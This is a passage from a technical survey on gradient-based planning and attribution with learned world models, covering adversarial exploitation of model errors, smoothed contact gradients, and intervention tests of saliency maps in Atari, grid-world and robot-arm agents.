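Their first method, online world modeling, plans with the current model, executes the plan in the simulator, and trains the model on what actually happened. The second, adversarial world modeling, doesn't need a simulator. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes to the latent *z* and action *a* that make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. It then trains the model to predict the original next latent *z*′ in spite of these changes, which means minimizing the average of

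max over small δ of ‖*f*(*z* + δ_z, *a* + δ_a) − *z*′‖²

The table shows success rates with replanning.

| Task | Original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | Original model with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial retraining helped on every task and made gradient planning at least as good as CEM, which is much slower. Online retraining helped only on PointMaze with replanning. Without replanning, it lowered the success rate on PointMaze from 24% to 14%, while adversarial retraining raised the rate to 70%.

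This is surprising because online retraining did fix the problem it was designed for. In Push-T, the original model was less accurate on planned trajectories than on recorded ones, and both kinds of retraining removed this gap. Apparently, a model can make correct predictions where the planner ends up and still have gradients that lead it to poor plans. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that adversarial retraining also smooths these gradients, and their plots of the planning cost on Push-T support this.

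This smoothing has a drawback for explanations. Take a world model with one number each for the state and action, *f* = *Âs* + *B̂a*. If its ordinary prediction error is *e*, and the changes to state and action can be at most ε_s and ε_a, the worst-case loss is

(|*e*| + ε_s|*Â*| + ε_a|*B̂*|)²

Training can reduce this loss by making the derivatives *Â* and *B̂* smaller, even if they were correct. Fang and colleagues' penalty on a model's Jacobian has the same side effect. Parthasarathy and colleagues measured planning success, which doesn't show whether the derivatives became more accurate.

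### A theorem about state gradients

An analyst who searches for a revealing scene optimizes states, while most planners optimize only actions. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, optimize both. Their planner, GRASP, treats the states along the way as free variables and penalizes each step that disagrees with the world model *F*:

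Σₜ ‖*F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *s*ₜ₊₁‖²

Gradients with respect to states were much easier to exploit than those with respect to actions. In one demonstration, slightly changing each of three states far from the goal along its gradient made the model predict that the state would reach the goal in a single step with no action. An image classifier can similarly mistake one object for another after a change too small for people to notice.

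Could a planner optimize states without using these gradients? Psenka and colleagues prove that no loss of a certain general form allows this. Their theorem considers two steps, from a fixed start *s*₀ through a free state *s*₁ to a fixed goal *g*. The loss can be any smooth function

*L* = Φ(*s*₁, *a*₀, *a*₁, *y*₀, *y*₁),  with *y*₀ = *F*(*s*₀, *a*₀) and *y*₁ = *F*(*s*₁, *a*₁)

States and actions must come from open, connected sets. Under these assumptions, no Φ has both of the following properties for every smooth model *F*:

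- The loss is lowest exactly for the trajectories that obey the model, meaning that *y*₀ = *s*₁ and *y*₁ = *g*.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to *s*₁ doesn't depend on the model's derivative with respect to the state. Two models that make the same two predictions always give the same gradient.

The proof starts from the chain rule:

∂*L*/∂*s*₁ = ∂Φ/∂*s*₁ + (∂*F*/∂*s*)ᵀ ∂Φ/∂*y*₁

Two smooth models can make the same predictions at these points but have completely different derivatives. The second property therefore requires ∂Φ/∂*y*₁ to be zero everywhere, so the loss cannot depend on *y*₁, the prediction for the second step. The loss is then the same for two models that agree on the first step but disagree about which second step reaches the goal, so it can't be lowest for the right trajectories in both. This contradicts the first property.

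The theorem shows only that a loss of this form can't avoid state gradients, not that those gradients are always misleading. GRASP gets around this by using updates that are not the gradient of any loss. It applies a stop-gradient to each state input of the world model, so it differentiates the model only with respect to the action. It also adds a term that pulls every prediction toward the goal, and noise that helps the states escape poor solutions.

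In a long version of Push-T, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of trials with the stop-gradient and 46.6% without it. Success here means the learned model predicts that the goal was reached, so an adversarial plan would count as a success. GRASP also periodically takes ordinary gradient steps through the whole rollout, which do use the state derivatives. Without these steps, its success rate fell to 1.6%.

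Blocking state gradients can help a planner, but it makes attribution to earlier states impossible or wrong. In the closed-loop gradient, each step contributes a factor of *A* + *BK*, and the stop-gradient removes *A*, the state's direct effect on the next state. In the earlier example of a self-correcting agent, *A* is 1.2 and *BK* is −0.5. Without *A*, the derivative of the action two steps later would be −0.25 instead of −0.49.

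### From planning to explanations

Searching for a latent that makes an agent brake has the same basic weakness as planning, because the search can succeed by finding an error in the model. More computation can make the result worse, and a high score in the model is no evidence that the result is real. But a strange result can also come from the agent itself. If an imperceptible pattern in an otherwise ordinary scene makes the policy brake, the search has found a weakness in the agent, though it may never matter in practice.

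A researcher can execute a plan because it starts from the agent's actual situation, but an optimized latent may describe a starting situation that the real environment can't produce. In a closed-loop rollout, the policy selects the actions rather than the analyst, so the oversized actions that misled DINO-WM on Wall can occur only if a generated frame causes the policy to choose them.

The round-trip check, which estimates the actions from the generated latents and compares them with the policy's choices, would still work for such a rollout. It would catch a case where the policy chooses "jump" but the CoinRun character stays on the ground. It would probably miss a buzzsaw that disappears for no reason, since the agent's actions don't affect the buzzsaw. It also wouldn't test whether the first state is possible.

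Ordinary saliency maps can also reflect a model's errors, even though they involve no search that could be drawn toward those errors. In Psenka and colleagues' demonstration, a tiny change to the state completely changed the model's prediction, so the gradient at the unchanged state already pointed toward an error. Integrated gradients have an additional problem, because the straight line from a black image to a game frame passes through half-dark frames that the model may never have seen.

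If the agent itself plans with the world model, its adversarial plans are part of why it acted as it did. An explanation computed with a defense the agent didn't have would then describe a different agent.

### Comparing the defenses

Other defenses keep the search close to familiar data. Boney and colleagues train a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. It turns an unfamiliar stretch *x* into *g*(*x*), a version shifted toward more likely ones, so the planner can penalize ‖*g*(*x*) − *x*‖². With this penalty, the reactor plan reached its target in about ten hours, much faster than hand-designed controllers. On the running robot, gradient planning failed completely without the denoiser, even though the world model was an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement can reveal uncertainty. With the denoiser, it scored 12,796,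 compared with 10,955 for CEM without one.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use a variational autoencoder as a prior on latents. The planner penalizes each predicted latent that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. In a task where a robot moves a piece of cloth, the penalty reduced the average distance from the goal from 9.2 to 5.4. The improvement may be overstated, because they tested only five scenes per task and reported the best of four penalty weights. With a heavier weight, the distance fell only to 8.2.

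*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) adds a second check on the predicted end state. A small network converts the latent into physical quantities such as positions, which must also match the goal. The full method raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%, but it also used gradients and started from plans proposed by a network that had learned from experts. Both checks depend on the same predicted latent, so if the model predicts an ordinary-looking success that won't happen, the prediction will pass both.

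| Defense | What it does well | Main limitation for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on latents | Discourages unfamiliar scenes | Misses ordinary-looking scenes that the actions wouldn't produce |
| Denoiser on states and actions | Also discourages unfamiliar combinations of the two | Discourages rare but real events |
| Ensemble | Reveals errors on which the models disagree | Misses errors that all the models share |
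| Second readout of the end state | Rejects latents that only resemble the goal | Trusts the predicted end state |
| Online retraining | Corrects predictions on planned trajectories | Requires the real environment, and new searches may find new errors |
| Adversarial retraining | Makes gradients smoother | Can shrink correct derivatives |
| Round-trip check | Catches actions that don't fit their predicted effects | Misses errors about things the agent doesn't control |
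| Blocking state gradients | Prevents tiny changes to states from misleading the search | Deletes a derivative that attributions need |

Few experiments compare these defenses directly. Tian and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks raised CEM's success rate on Wall from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. The four added networks presumably learned from the same incorrect positions, which would explain why disagreement among the networks revealed only part of the problem.

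### Rare states that a prior can hide

A prior measures how common a scene is in the training data, but an analyst usually wants to know whether it's possible. These can be very different. Suppose the search maximizes

score + α log *p*

where the score is high for scenes in which the agent fails, *p* is the scene's probability under the prior, and α is the weight of the prior. Let a dangerous scene be 10,000 times less common than an ordinary one. Its penalty is then larger by α × ln 10,000, or about 9.2α. If its score is 5 points higher, the search will prefer it when α is 0.5 but return the ordinary scene when α is 1. The agent's weakness is the same in both cases.

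An impossible scene could have the same score as the dangerous one, and the prior could wrongly assign it a probability only 1,000 times lower than that of the ordinary scene. Its penalty would then be only 6.9α, so the search would always rank it above the real danger. Strengthening the prior would widen the gap between them.

The scenes that matter most for safety are often rare. Near-collisions were missing from Rupprecht's generated frames, and Rempe and colleagues weakened their traffic prior so that it would allow crashes. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states.

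Such a bias can also affect an agent that uses the prior while learning. Boney and colleagues' agent learned to run within a few attempts but stopped improving after about ten. They attribute the plateau at least partly to the denoiser, which discouraged the agent from trying unfamiliar movements.

An analyst can reveal the bias by repeating the search with several values of α and checking which scenes appear as the prior weakens. The round-trip check is less biased in principle, because it penalizes scenes that don't fit the actions rather than scenes that are uncommon. But its small network learned from the same recordings as the world model, so it might wrongly reject a real skid on an icy road as a mismatch.

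## Smoothed contacts and the importance of objects never touched

An explanation can also be wrong in a familiar scene if something abrupt could happen there, such as a robot's hand touching a cup. If the world model makes the contact gradual, it creates a smoothing artifact in which the cup seems to influence later events even if the hand never touches it.

### The derivative of a contact

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ideal contact, separated bodies exert no force on each other. Moving one slightly has no effect on the other, so the derivative is zero.

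What happens at the moment of contact depends on the outcome being measured. In *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*, Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021) use the example of a robot pushing a box along a line. Until the robot reaches the box, its commanded position has no effect on the box's final position. After that, the box's final position changes in proportion to the commanded position. A graph of one against the other has a kink at the point of contact, with a slope of zero before it and a constant, nonzero slope after it.

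Other outcomes jump when an input changes slightly. A ball that barely clears a wall lands far beyond it, while a ball thrown slightly lower stops at the wall. Similarly, a grasp holds or slips, and a robot near a ledge stays up or falls. The derivative can be zero on both sides of the jump even though the outcomes are very different, because the whole change happens at a single point, where there is no finite derivative.

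If a robot sees a vase and steers around it, the vase has zero physical influence on the robot but still affects its path. In the closed-loop gradient, this effect passes through the policy, and a good explanation should include it. A smoothing artifact passes through the world model instead, as if the vase were pushing the robot from a distance. An analyst can separate the two by recomputing the gradient with a stop-gradient on the policy's view of the vase.

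### How an analyst's choice sets an object's importance

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, train robots in a simulator that multiplies the contact force by a logistic function:

*s*(*d*) = 1/(1 + exp(−κ*d*))

Here *d* is how deeply two objects overlap, so it is negative when they are apart. A larger κ makes the contact more abrupt. The slope, κ*s*(1 − *s*), measures how much a small movement of the object changes the contact. The table gives *s* and its slope for an object 0.2 units away (*d* = −0.2), and the slope for one 0.02 units away.

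| κ | *s* at 0.2 units | Slope at 0.2 units | Slope at 0.02 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.35 | 4.81 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 9.83 |
| 100 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000002 | 10.50 |
| Hard contact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot touches neither object in any row, yet the farther object's importance falls by a factor of about five million when the analyst raises κ from 10 to 100. On a saliency map scaled to its brightest point, the farther object would be 42% as bright as the nearer one at κ = 10 and invisible at κ = 100.

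Making the contact more abrupt can raise an object's importance before lowering it. The nearer object's slope rises until κ is about 77, then falls to about 0.000002 at κ = 1,000.

The row for κ = 20 shows why this error is easy to miss. The model's force on the farther object is wrong by less than 2% of a full contact, which may be hard to see in a video, but the slope is still 0.35. A learned world model has no κ setting, so the analyst may not know how gradual its contacts are, which depends on its architecture, training and data.

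### Why networks and simulators make contacts gradual

Many different functions can fit the same recordings, and deep learning tends to find a smooth one. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) attribute this partly to standard training and partly to penalties added to prevent overfitting. They trained 100 networks to predict the velocity of an object falling onto soft ground and another 100 for ground 25 times as stiff. The mean squared error was 413% higher for the stiff ground, even though they had carefully tuned the training for each case. They found the smoothing particularly harmful when data are sparse. This is a problem for explaining competent agents, whose recordings may contain few collisions.

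The smoothing can affect the predictions as well as the derivatives. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand moving above a cloth without touching it. A faulty model may predict that the cloth deforms in the direction of the hand's motion. The paper measures this failure by comparing the real and predicted motion of objects that should stay still.

Programmers also soften contacts on purpose, because very stiff forces are difficult to simulate and differentiate. When Parmar and colleagues dropped a 10-centimeter die in the physics simulator MuJoCo, at a stiffness close to the default, it sank 12 millimeters into the floor. If the agent's real environment is MuJoCo, an accurate world model should reproduce this softness. But MuJoCo normally applies contact forces only once objects overlap, so an object the agent never touches exerts no contact force on it.

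Policies trained with contacts that are too soft fail outside the simulator they were trained in. Aditya and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance, then tested it in MuJoCo. It fell in all 20 runs with κ = 50, in 16 with κ = 100, and in none with κ = 300, where a lower κ means softer contacts.

### Two ways to estimate a gradient near a jump

Adding noise is another way to smooth a contact. Instead of differentiating the outcome *f* at one input θ, one differentiates the average outcome over many slightly different inputs:

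*F*(θ) = average of *f*(θ + *w*), where *w* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare two estimates of this derivative. The first-order estimate computes the derivative of *f* at each noisy input and averages the results. The zeroth-order estimate uses only the outcomes. In the simplest case, it is the average of

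[*f*(θ + *w*) − *f*(θ)] × *w*/σ²

For smooth functions, the first-order and zeroth-order estimates are both right on average, and the first-order estimate usually varies less. But the first-order estimate fails at a jump. Let *f* be 1 if a hand touches an object and 0 otherwise, with the object 0.2 units away and σ = 0.1. The hand touches the object in 2.3% of noisy runs, and this probability rises at a rate of 0.54 per unit as the hand moves closer. But *f* is flat at every sampled position, so every sampled derivative is zero and the first-order estimate is always zero. The zeroth-order estimate averages 0.54, because a few runs reach the object.

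Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the first-order estimate correct on average but often doesn't help in practice. Suppose a sampled derivative is 1,000 with probability 0.1% and otherwise zero. Its average is 1 and its variance is 999. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros, in which case the observed variance is also zero. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It can also affect explanations. If an analyst averages saliency maps over slightly altered scenes, the maps may all agree because they all missed the same contact.

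They then used both estimates to optimize simulated tasks. The zeroth-order estimate succeeded in all four of these:

| Task | Abrupt event | With first-order gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball as far as possible | The ball hits a wall | Got stuck where changing the angle had no effect |
| Hit a pivoting bar so that it spins fast | The ball misses the bar | Moved the shot past the end of the bar and never recovered |
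| Drag an object by friction | The contact slides off | Improved quickly, then got worse |
| Bounce balls to a target with a paddle | The ball hits or misses the paddle | Still missed many balls |

The bar is the most relevant case for explanations. Hitting it farther out makes it spin faster, so the gradient points outward all the way to the bar's end. An explanation of a successful shot based on this gradient would omit that end, even if the ball had nearly missed the bar.

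In another task, one block pushed another with a spring between them. First-order gradients worked better when the spring was soft, and zeroth-order gradients worked better when it was 100 times as stiff. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues therefore combine the two estimates, giving the first-order one less weight when they disagree too much.

### How much the jumps matter in practice

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (April 2026) and confirmed that first-order gradients fail at explicit jumps. However, they had to set the limit on acceptable disagreement between the estimates anywhere from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. With few samples, the combined method could also ignore useful first-order gradients. In the stiff-spring task, the problem was ordinary noise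 in the estimates rather than bias.

Their replacement looks for outcomes that vary a lot while the derivatives barely vary. It trusts the first-order estimate only if

variance of derivatives + allowance for sampling error ≥ 2(1 − *c*) × (variance of outcomes)/σ² − 2 × (average derivative)²

With *c* = 0.3, this worked on all the repeated tasks, and results barely changed for any *c* from 0.1 to 0.9. In the hand example, if the hand is exactly at the threshold, half of the noisy runs make contact. The variance of the outcomes is then 0.25 and the right side is 35, while the derivatives are all zero, so the test detects the jump.

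An analyst could run this test before trusting an attribution, but the test can't detect a contact that none of the samples reached. If the object is 0.2 units away, all ten samples will miss it 79% of the time.

Onoda and colleagues also trained three standard simulated robots, two of them with contacts 10 and 50 times as stiff as usual. Weighting the two estimates by their observed variance at each time step worked well without any test for jumps. They conclude that noise was a bigger problem than hidden bias in these benchmarks. This result is encouraging for training, but an explanation may depend on a single contact that the gradient misses.

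### The case for smooth world models

Smoothing can help when training a policy. In *PWM* (2024; ICLR 2025), Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues write that for gradient-based optimization "we don't want world models to be accurate". They want smooth models that lead the optimizer to a good solution.

Their simplest example is again a ball thrown toward a wall. The ball sticks wherever it hits, so every throw that reaches the wall covers the same horizontal distance. They started from one angle and followed gradients through the true function and through two networks that approximated it. The last column shows how far each result fell short of the best possible.

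| Function | Model error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| More strongly smoothed network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate function led to the best throw, and Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-legged robot, where more smoothing increased the world model's error but improved the final policy. Across five simulated robots, their method also earned more reward than one that used the simulator's own derivatives, although it did not scale well to the most complex robot. When they stiffened a hopping robot's contacts, the other method's reward fell by 48%, while their method's reward barely changed.

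There is good evidence that smoothing helps, but the wording about accuracy is too strong. The result for the four-legged robot compares only three world models, and in another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues found that their policies needed better-trained world models to earn high rewards. Smoothing seems to help despite the errors it introduces.

The smoothing that makes the model useful for training can also make it misleading as an explanation. Suppose the ball hits the middle of the wall. The smooth model's gradient indicates that a slightly different angle would have changed the distance. This helps a learner by pointing toward throws that clear the wall, but it is false about this throw, because the ball would still have hit the wall at a slightly different angle. A training gradient is useful if it leads to better actions, including ones the agent has never tried, whereas an attribution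 has to describe what influenced the action the agent took.

If the agent learned through a smooth model, the model's gradients shaped what it learned. They may explain why the agent learned to keep its distance from walls, but they still don't show that a wall affected a throw that went nowhere near it.

### Hard contacts with soft gradients

Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, avoid choosing between realistic contacts and useful gradients. They simulate the motion with hard contacts but compute the gradients as if objects exerted small forces on each other from a distance. If *F* is the original dynamics and *F̃* the softened version, they use

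stop(*F*) + *F̃* − stop(*F̃*)

where "stop" is a stop-gradient. When the simulation runs, the last two terms cancel and leave *F*. In the gradient, both terms with a stop-gradient vanish and leave the derivative of *F̃*, evaluated along the original trajectory. Without this trick, the artificial forces would make a four-legged robot hover above the floor.

In a billiards example, the goal is to find a force on the white ball that sends the black ball to a target. If the white ball misses, the true derivative of the black ball's final position with respect to the force is zero. The softened gradient is nonzero, so the optimizer can use it to make the balls collide. In a harder task, a simulated player has to hit a ball with a racket in one hand and catch it with the other. The ball initially misses both hands. Planning solved this task with softened gradients but not with ordinary ones.

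For an explanation, this combination is riskier than a visibly soft simulation, where a hovering robot reveals the artificial forces. Here the trajectory looks completely realistic, but the gradient credits a collision that never happened. The analyst can turn the softening off and recompute the gradient. The difference between the two maps shows how much of the attribution comes from the artificial forces.

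Hard contacts don't guarantee correct derivatives. Paulus and colleagues simulated a point bouncing off a surface with perfectly elastic collisions, and the gradient had the wrong sign however small they made the time steps. When they modeled the contact as a stiff spring instead, smaller steps reduced the error. They therefore also shorten the steps automatically during collisions.

Aditya and colleagues average gradients only around contacts that occur. When a foot hits the ground with more than 400 newtons, their simulator runs ten copies with slightly different foot positions and speeds, then continues from the average state. In one test, the effect of the robot's height on its later vertical speed differed markedly between copies. The gradient of a single hard landing may therefore depend on details too small to matter to a reader. Averaging over similar landings gives a more stable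 gradient, and because it starts from an actual contact, it doesn't make distant objects important.

### When a smoothed gradient answers a real question

Robots' movements vary slightly from run to run, and many policies act partly at random. A smoothed gradient can show how an object's position affects the average outcome.

The logistic function has an exact interpretation of this kind: if the distance between hand and object follows a logistic distribution with standard deviation 1.8/κ, then *s*(*d*) is the probability of contact. At κ = 10, the standard deviation is 0.18, and the slope of 1.05 is the rate at which the probability of contact rises as the object moves closer. If the hand's position actually has a standard deviation of only 0.018, the right value for κ is 100 and the right slope is 0.0000002. Measuring how much the robot's movements vary therefore gives the analyst a reason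 to prefer one κ over another.

This works for the contact itself but not necessarily for what the agent does afterward. Suppose a robot stops if a cup moves by more than half of what a full push would cause. With real noise at κ = 10, the hand gives the cup a full push in 12% of runs, and the robot stops in those. In the smoothed world model, the cup moves by 12% of a full push in every run, so the robot never stops. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues similarly note that smoothing the dynamics and adding noise to the actions lead to different average outcomes. A safer way to explain average behavior is to simulate many noisy runs with hard contacts and use the zeroth-order estimate.

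Kinks are easier to handle than jumps. When Suh, Pang and Tedrake average derivatives over noisy runs of the robot and the box, some runs reach the box and have a nonzero derivative, so the first-order average is correct. The result behaves as if the robot pushed the box from a distance, which *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) compares to a force field. Suh, Pang and Tedrake reduce the noise as their planner improves, so that its final plan fits the original contacts.

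### Repeating the attribution at several smoothing levels

An analyst can apply this idea by computing the same attribution several times, with less smoothing each time. The analyst should keep the trajectory fixed, for example by smoothing only the gradients. Otherwise, changing the smoothing also changes the trajectory, and it becomes unclear which of the two changed the attribution.

If the attribution settles at a nonzero value as the contacts harden, it doesn't depend on the artificial forces. The agent may have touched the object or reacted to seeing it. If the attribution fades to zero, the agent came close to the object but didn't touch it. The analyst can then report that contact was possible within a certain distance, but not that the object caused the action. If the attribution keeps changing size or sign, a single derivative describes it poorly, and the analyst should report the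 outcomes of several larger changes instead.

Telling these cases apart takes at least three levels of κ. In the logistic example, the nearer object's slope is 2.48 at κ = 10 and 10.5 at κ = 100, so an analyst comparing only these two might conclude that the contact was real. The analyst would see the slope vanish only with a much harder contact, such as κ = 1,000.

With a learned world model, adding noise to the inputs can only increase the smoothing. If the network already blurs contacts as much as noise of 0.18 would, adding independent noise of 0.05 raises the total to just 0.187, so the attribution will look stable even if it is entirely an artifact. The analyst should first move the object toward the agent in the model, in small steps, to find the distance at which the model starts to predict an effect. Training several world models with different amounts of smoothing, as Georgiev and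 colleagues did, can also show whether an attribution depends on the blur. But if all the models predict that the cup will move before the hand reaches it, their agreement is not evidence of how the real cup behaves.

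## Checking attributions by changing the real environment

The direct way to find out whether a cup affects a robot is to move the real cup and watch the robot. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did the equivalent for agents that play Atari games. They turned explanations that people had drawn from saliency maps into predictions, then tested those predictions by editing the games.

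### Forty-six claims and three tests

They first reviewed 90 papers that cited the main ways of making saliency maps for game-playing agents. Eleven of these used maps as evidence about an agent's behavior, and they made 46 claims. All 46 treated a bright area as something the agent was attending to, and 40 also explained the behavior, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One was Rupprecht's finding that the Seaquest agent had not learned to surface. Another was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorized its route, which researchers tested by placing an extra pellet right next to the route. The agent left it there. Greydanus's conclusion that a Pong agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves was among the untested claims.

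Atrey and colleagues consider some of the claims impossible to refute, such as one that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. (One could at least replace the diver with an enemy and see whether the agent reacts the same way.) They recommend specifying, for each claim, which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behavior should result. Practice seems to have changed little since then. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

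### Editing Breakout and Amidar

The experiments used three kinds of map. A Jacobian map is a gradient with respect to the pixels. A perturbation map, the kind Greydanus made, shows the effect of blurring patches of the image. An object map shows the effect of covering a whole object with the background color. All three concern changes to the pixels but not to the game's state, so the altered image may be one the game could never draw.

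Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state itself, using a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object and then renders a matching image. Such an edit should preserve the concept being tested. For example, a tunnel moved sideways is still a tunnel. A "fat-hand" intervention changes more than intended, as when moving the player away from an enemy also changes the player's distance to everything else.

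In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the wall, the tunnel was dimmer in the map when it was on the left and brighter when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was.

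This undermines the map as evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels. It doesn't show that the agent lacks this habit, because the researchers measured the map's brightness, not where the ball went. They could have tested the behavior by counting how often the ball entered the shifted tunnel.

The second experiment did measure behavior. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers, and ran each version 50 times. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died earlier, and the resets and random numbers did the most damage. The score's brightness in the maps hardly changed. For object maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly identified a surprising influence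 on the agent, but they could not show which changes to the score would matter.

The third experiment tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach. In recorded play, perturbation maps showed a weak tendency of this kind, with correlations between brightness and distance ranging from −0.32 to −0.19 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant.

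Pong provides a clearer example of a misleading map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* explains that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, to judge the ball's height. Maps of these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agents watch everything relevant but doesn't reveal this reliance on the opponent. Researchers discovered it by hiding the opponent or changing how it moves, which made the agents play worse. A drop in score could also mean that an agent copes badly with anything new, so it would help to compare it with the drop after an equally strange change that doesn't affect the opponent.

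### What carries over to gradients through a world model

Atrey and colleagues did not test gradients that pass through a world model. Their central objection still applies, because a derivative with respect to pixels is weak evidence of how the agent interprets a tunnel or a buzzsaw. A gradient with respect to the simulated object's state avoids part of this problem, but the world model must then be tested too.

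That test is fairly simple to design, since it involves editing the earlier state in the real game and checking the later action. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits work poorly for agents with memory. If an object vanishes after such an agent has seen it, the agent may react to its memory of the object or to the disappearance. Making a single edit before the object comes into view avoids this problem.

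### Environments built for one question

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) built small grid worlds, each to answer one question about an agent. One tests for the external memory that motivated the CoinRun project. A tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor shows whether the reward is on the left or right at the far end, and the agent can see only the squares next to it. An agent with internal memory and one without both chose the correct side in at least 97% of runs.

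The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway down the corridor. The agent with memory still succeeded in 99.6% of runs. The other agent succeeded in 10.7% or 0.4%, depending on the tile. It had kept track of the tile by walking along the corresponding wall, and the push removed that information.

Another world tests a path that runs through the agent's own action. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens the door. Déletang and colleagues measured how the door affects the reward by way of the key:

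effect of a door state = Σₖ P(reward | key forced to *k*) × P(agent chooses *k* | door forced to that state)

Here *k* is either taking the key or leaving it. For an agent that always took the key when the door was closed but only about half the time when it was open, the result was 0.978 for a closed door and 0.744 for an open one. For an agent that always took the key, the two values were almost equal. This calculation is the counterpart, for large changes, of separating *BK* from *A* in the closed-loop gradient. The actual success rate with an open door was 99.5%, because the agent doesn't need the key to get through. The 0.744 is lower because the calculation averages the value of the key over open and closed doors.

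### Removing a robot's inputs while it works

Hand-built worlds are small, and the analyst must guess the right hypothesis in advance. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a more realistic policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which controls a robot arm. The policy receives images from an outside camera and a wrist camera, readings of the arm's state, and a written instruction. They tested it on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

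For each task, they divided one successful run into three to six phases at points where the arm's movements changed. They then reran the task from the same start, replacing some of the inputs during chosen phases with uninformative ones, such as an average image or an empty instruction. This changed how the arm moved and therefore which images it received later, so each rerun included the indirect effects of the replacement.

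Every combination of phase and input received a Shapley value, which is its average contribution to success when one restores the combinations one at a time in random order:

φ(*b*) = average over orders of [*V*(those restored before *b*, plus *b*) − *V*(those restored before *b*)]

Kim and Park used the success rate as *V* and sampled 128 orders per task. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In one group of tasks, for example, the wrist camera mattered most at the start and the arm's own state mattered most later.

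They checked the ranking by removing the top one to five combinations and, separately, by keeping only those. The table shows how much success was lost in the first case and recovered in the second.

| Ranking based on | Loss after removal | Recovery when kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from reruns | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one combination at a time, with reruns | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
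| Chance | 0.278 | 0.005 |

A single-frame saliency map measures roughly the immediate change in the action. This measure did worse than the full method on both tests, which supports following effects through later states. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the tests measure success and the rankings from reruns were built from success. Removing one combination at a time did nearly as well as the full method on the first test, so most of the full method's advantage there seems to come from the reruns, not the Shapley values.

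Inputs could also substitute for each other. Among 1,046 pairs, restoring the later input raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier one was present and by 0.082 when it was missing. Kim and Park had selected these pairs for a negative interaction, meaning that the later input helps more when the earlier one is missing, so the selection explains part of the 3.3-fold increase. In new runs with the strongest pairs, the interaction was still negative on average, though less consistently for individual pairs. For these pairs, the arm's deviation from its original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimeters, but the later input often made the task succeed without bringing the arm back to that path. An analyst who removes one cause and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that the cause did nothing in the original run.

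The method shows when the robot needs its camera, but not which object in the image it needs. The average images used as replacements never occur in normal operation, but gray, blurred and noisy replacements gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

### Three questions about one stop

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor past a door, and a person steps out at a random moment in the first ten seconds. The robot stops if it is in front of the door at that moment. Normally it is in front of the door between seconds 3 and 5, but today a box in the corridor delays it, so it would be there between seconds 5 and 7. The person steps out at second 6, and the robot stops. Did the box cause the stop?

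A gradient measures how sensitive the decision is to a tiny change. If the box moved by a millimeter, the robot would arrive a few milliseconds earlier or later but would still stop, so the derivative is zero.

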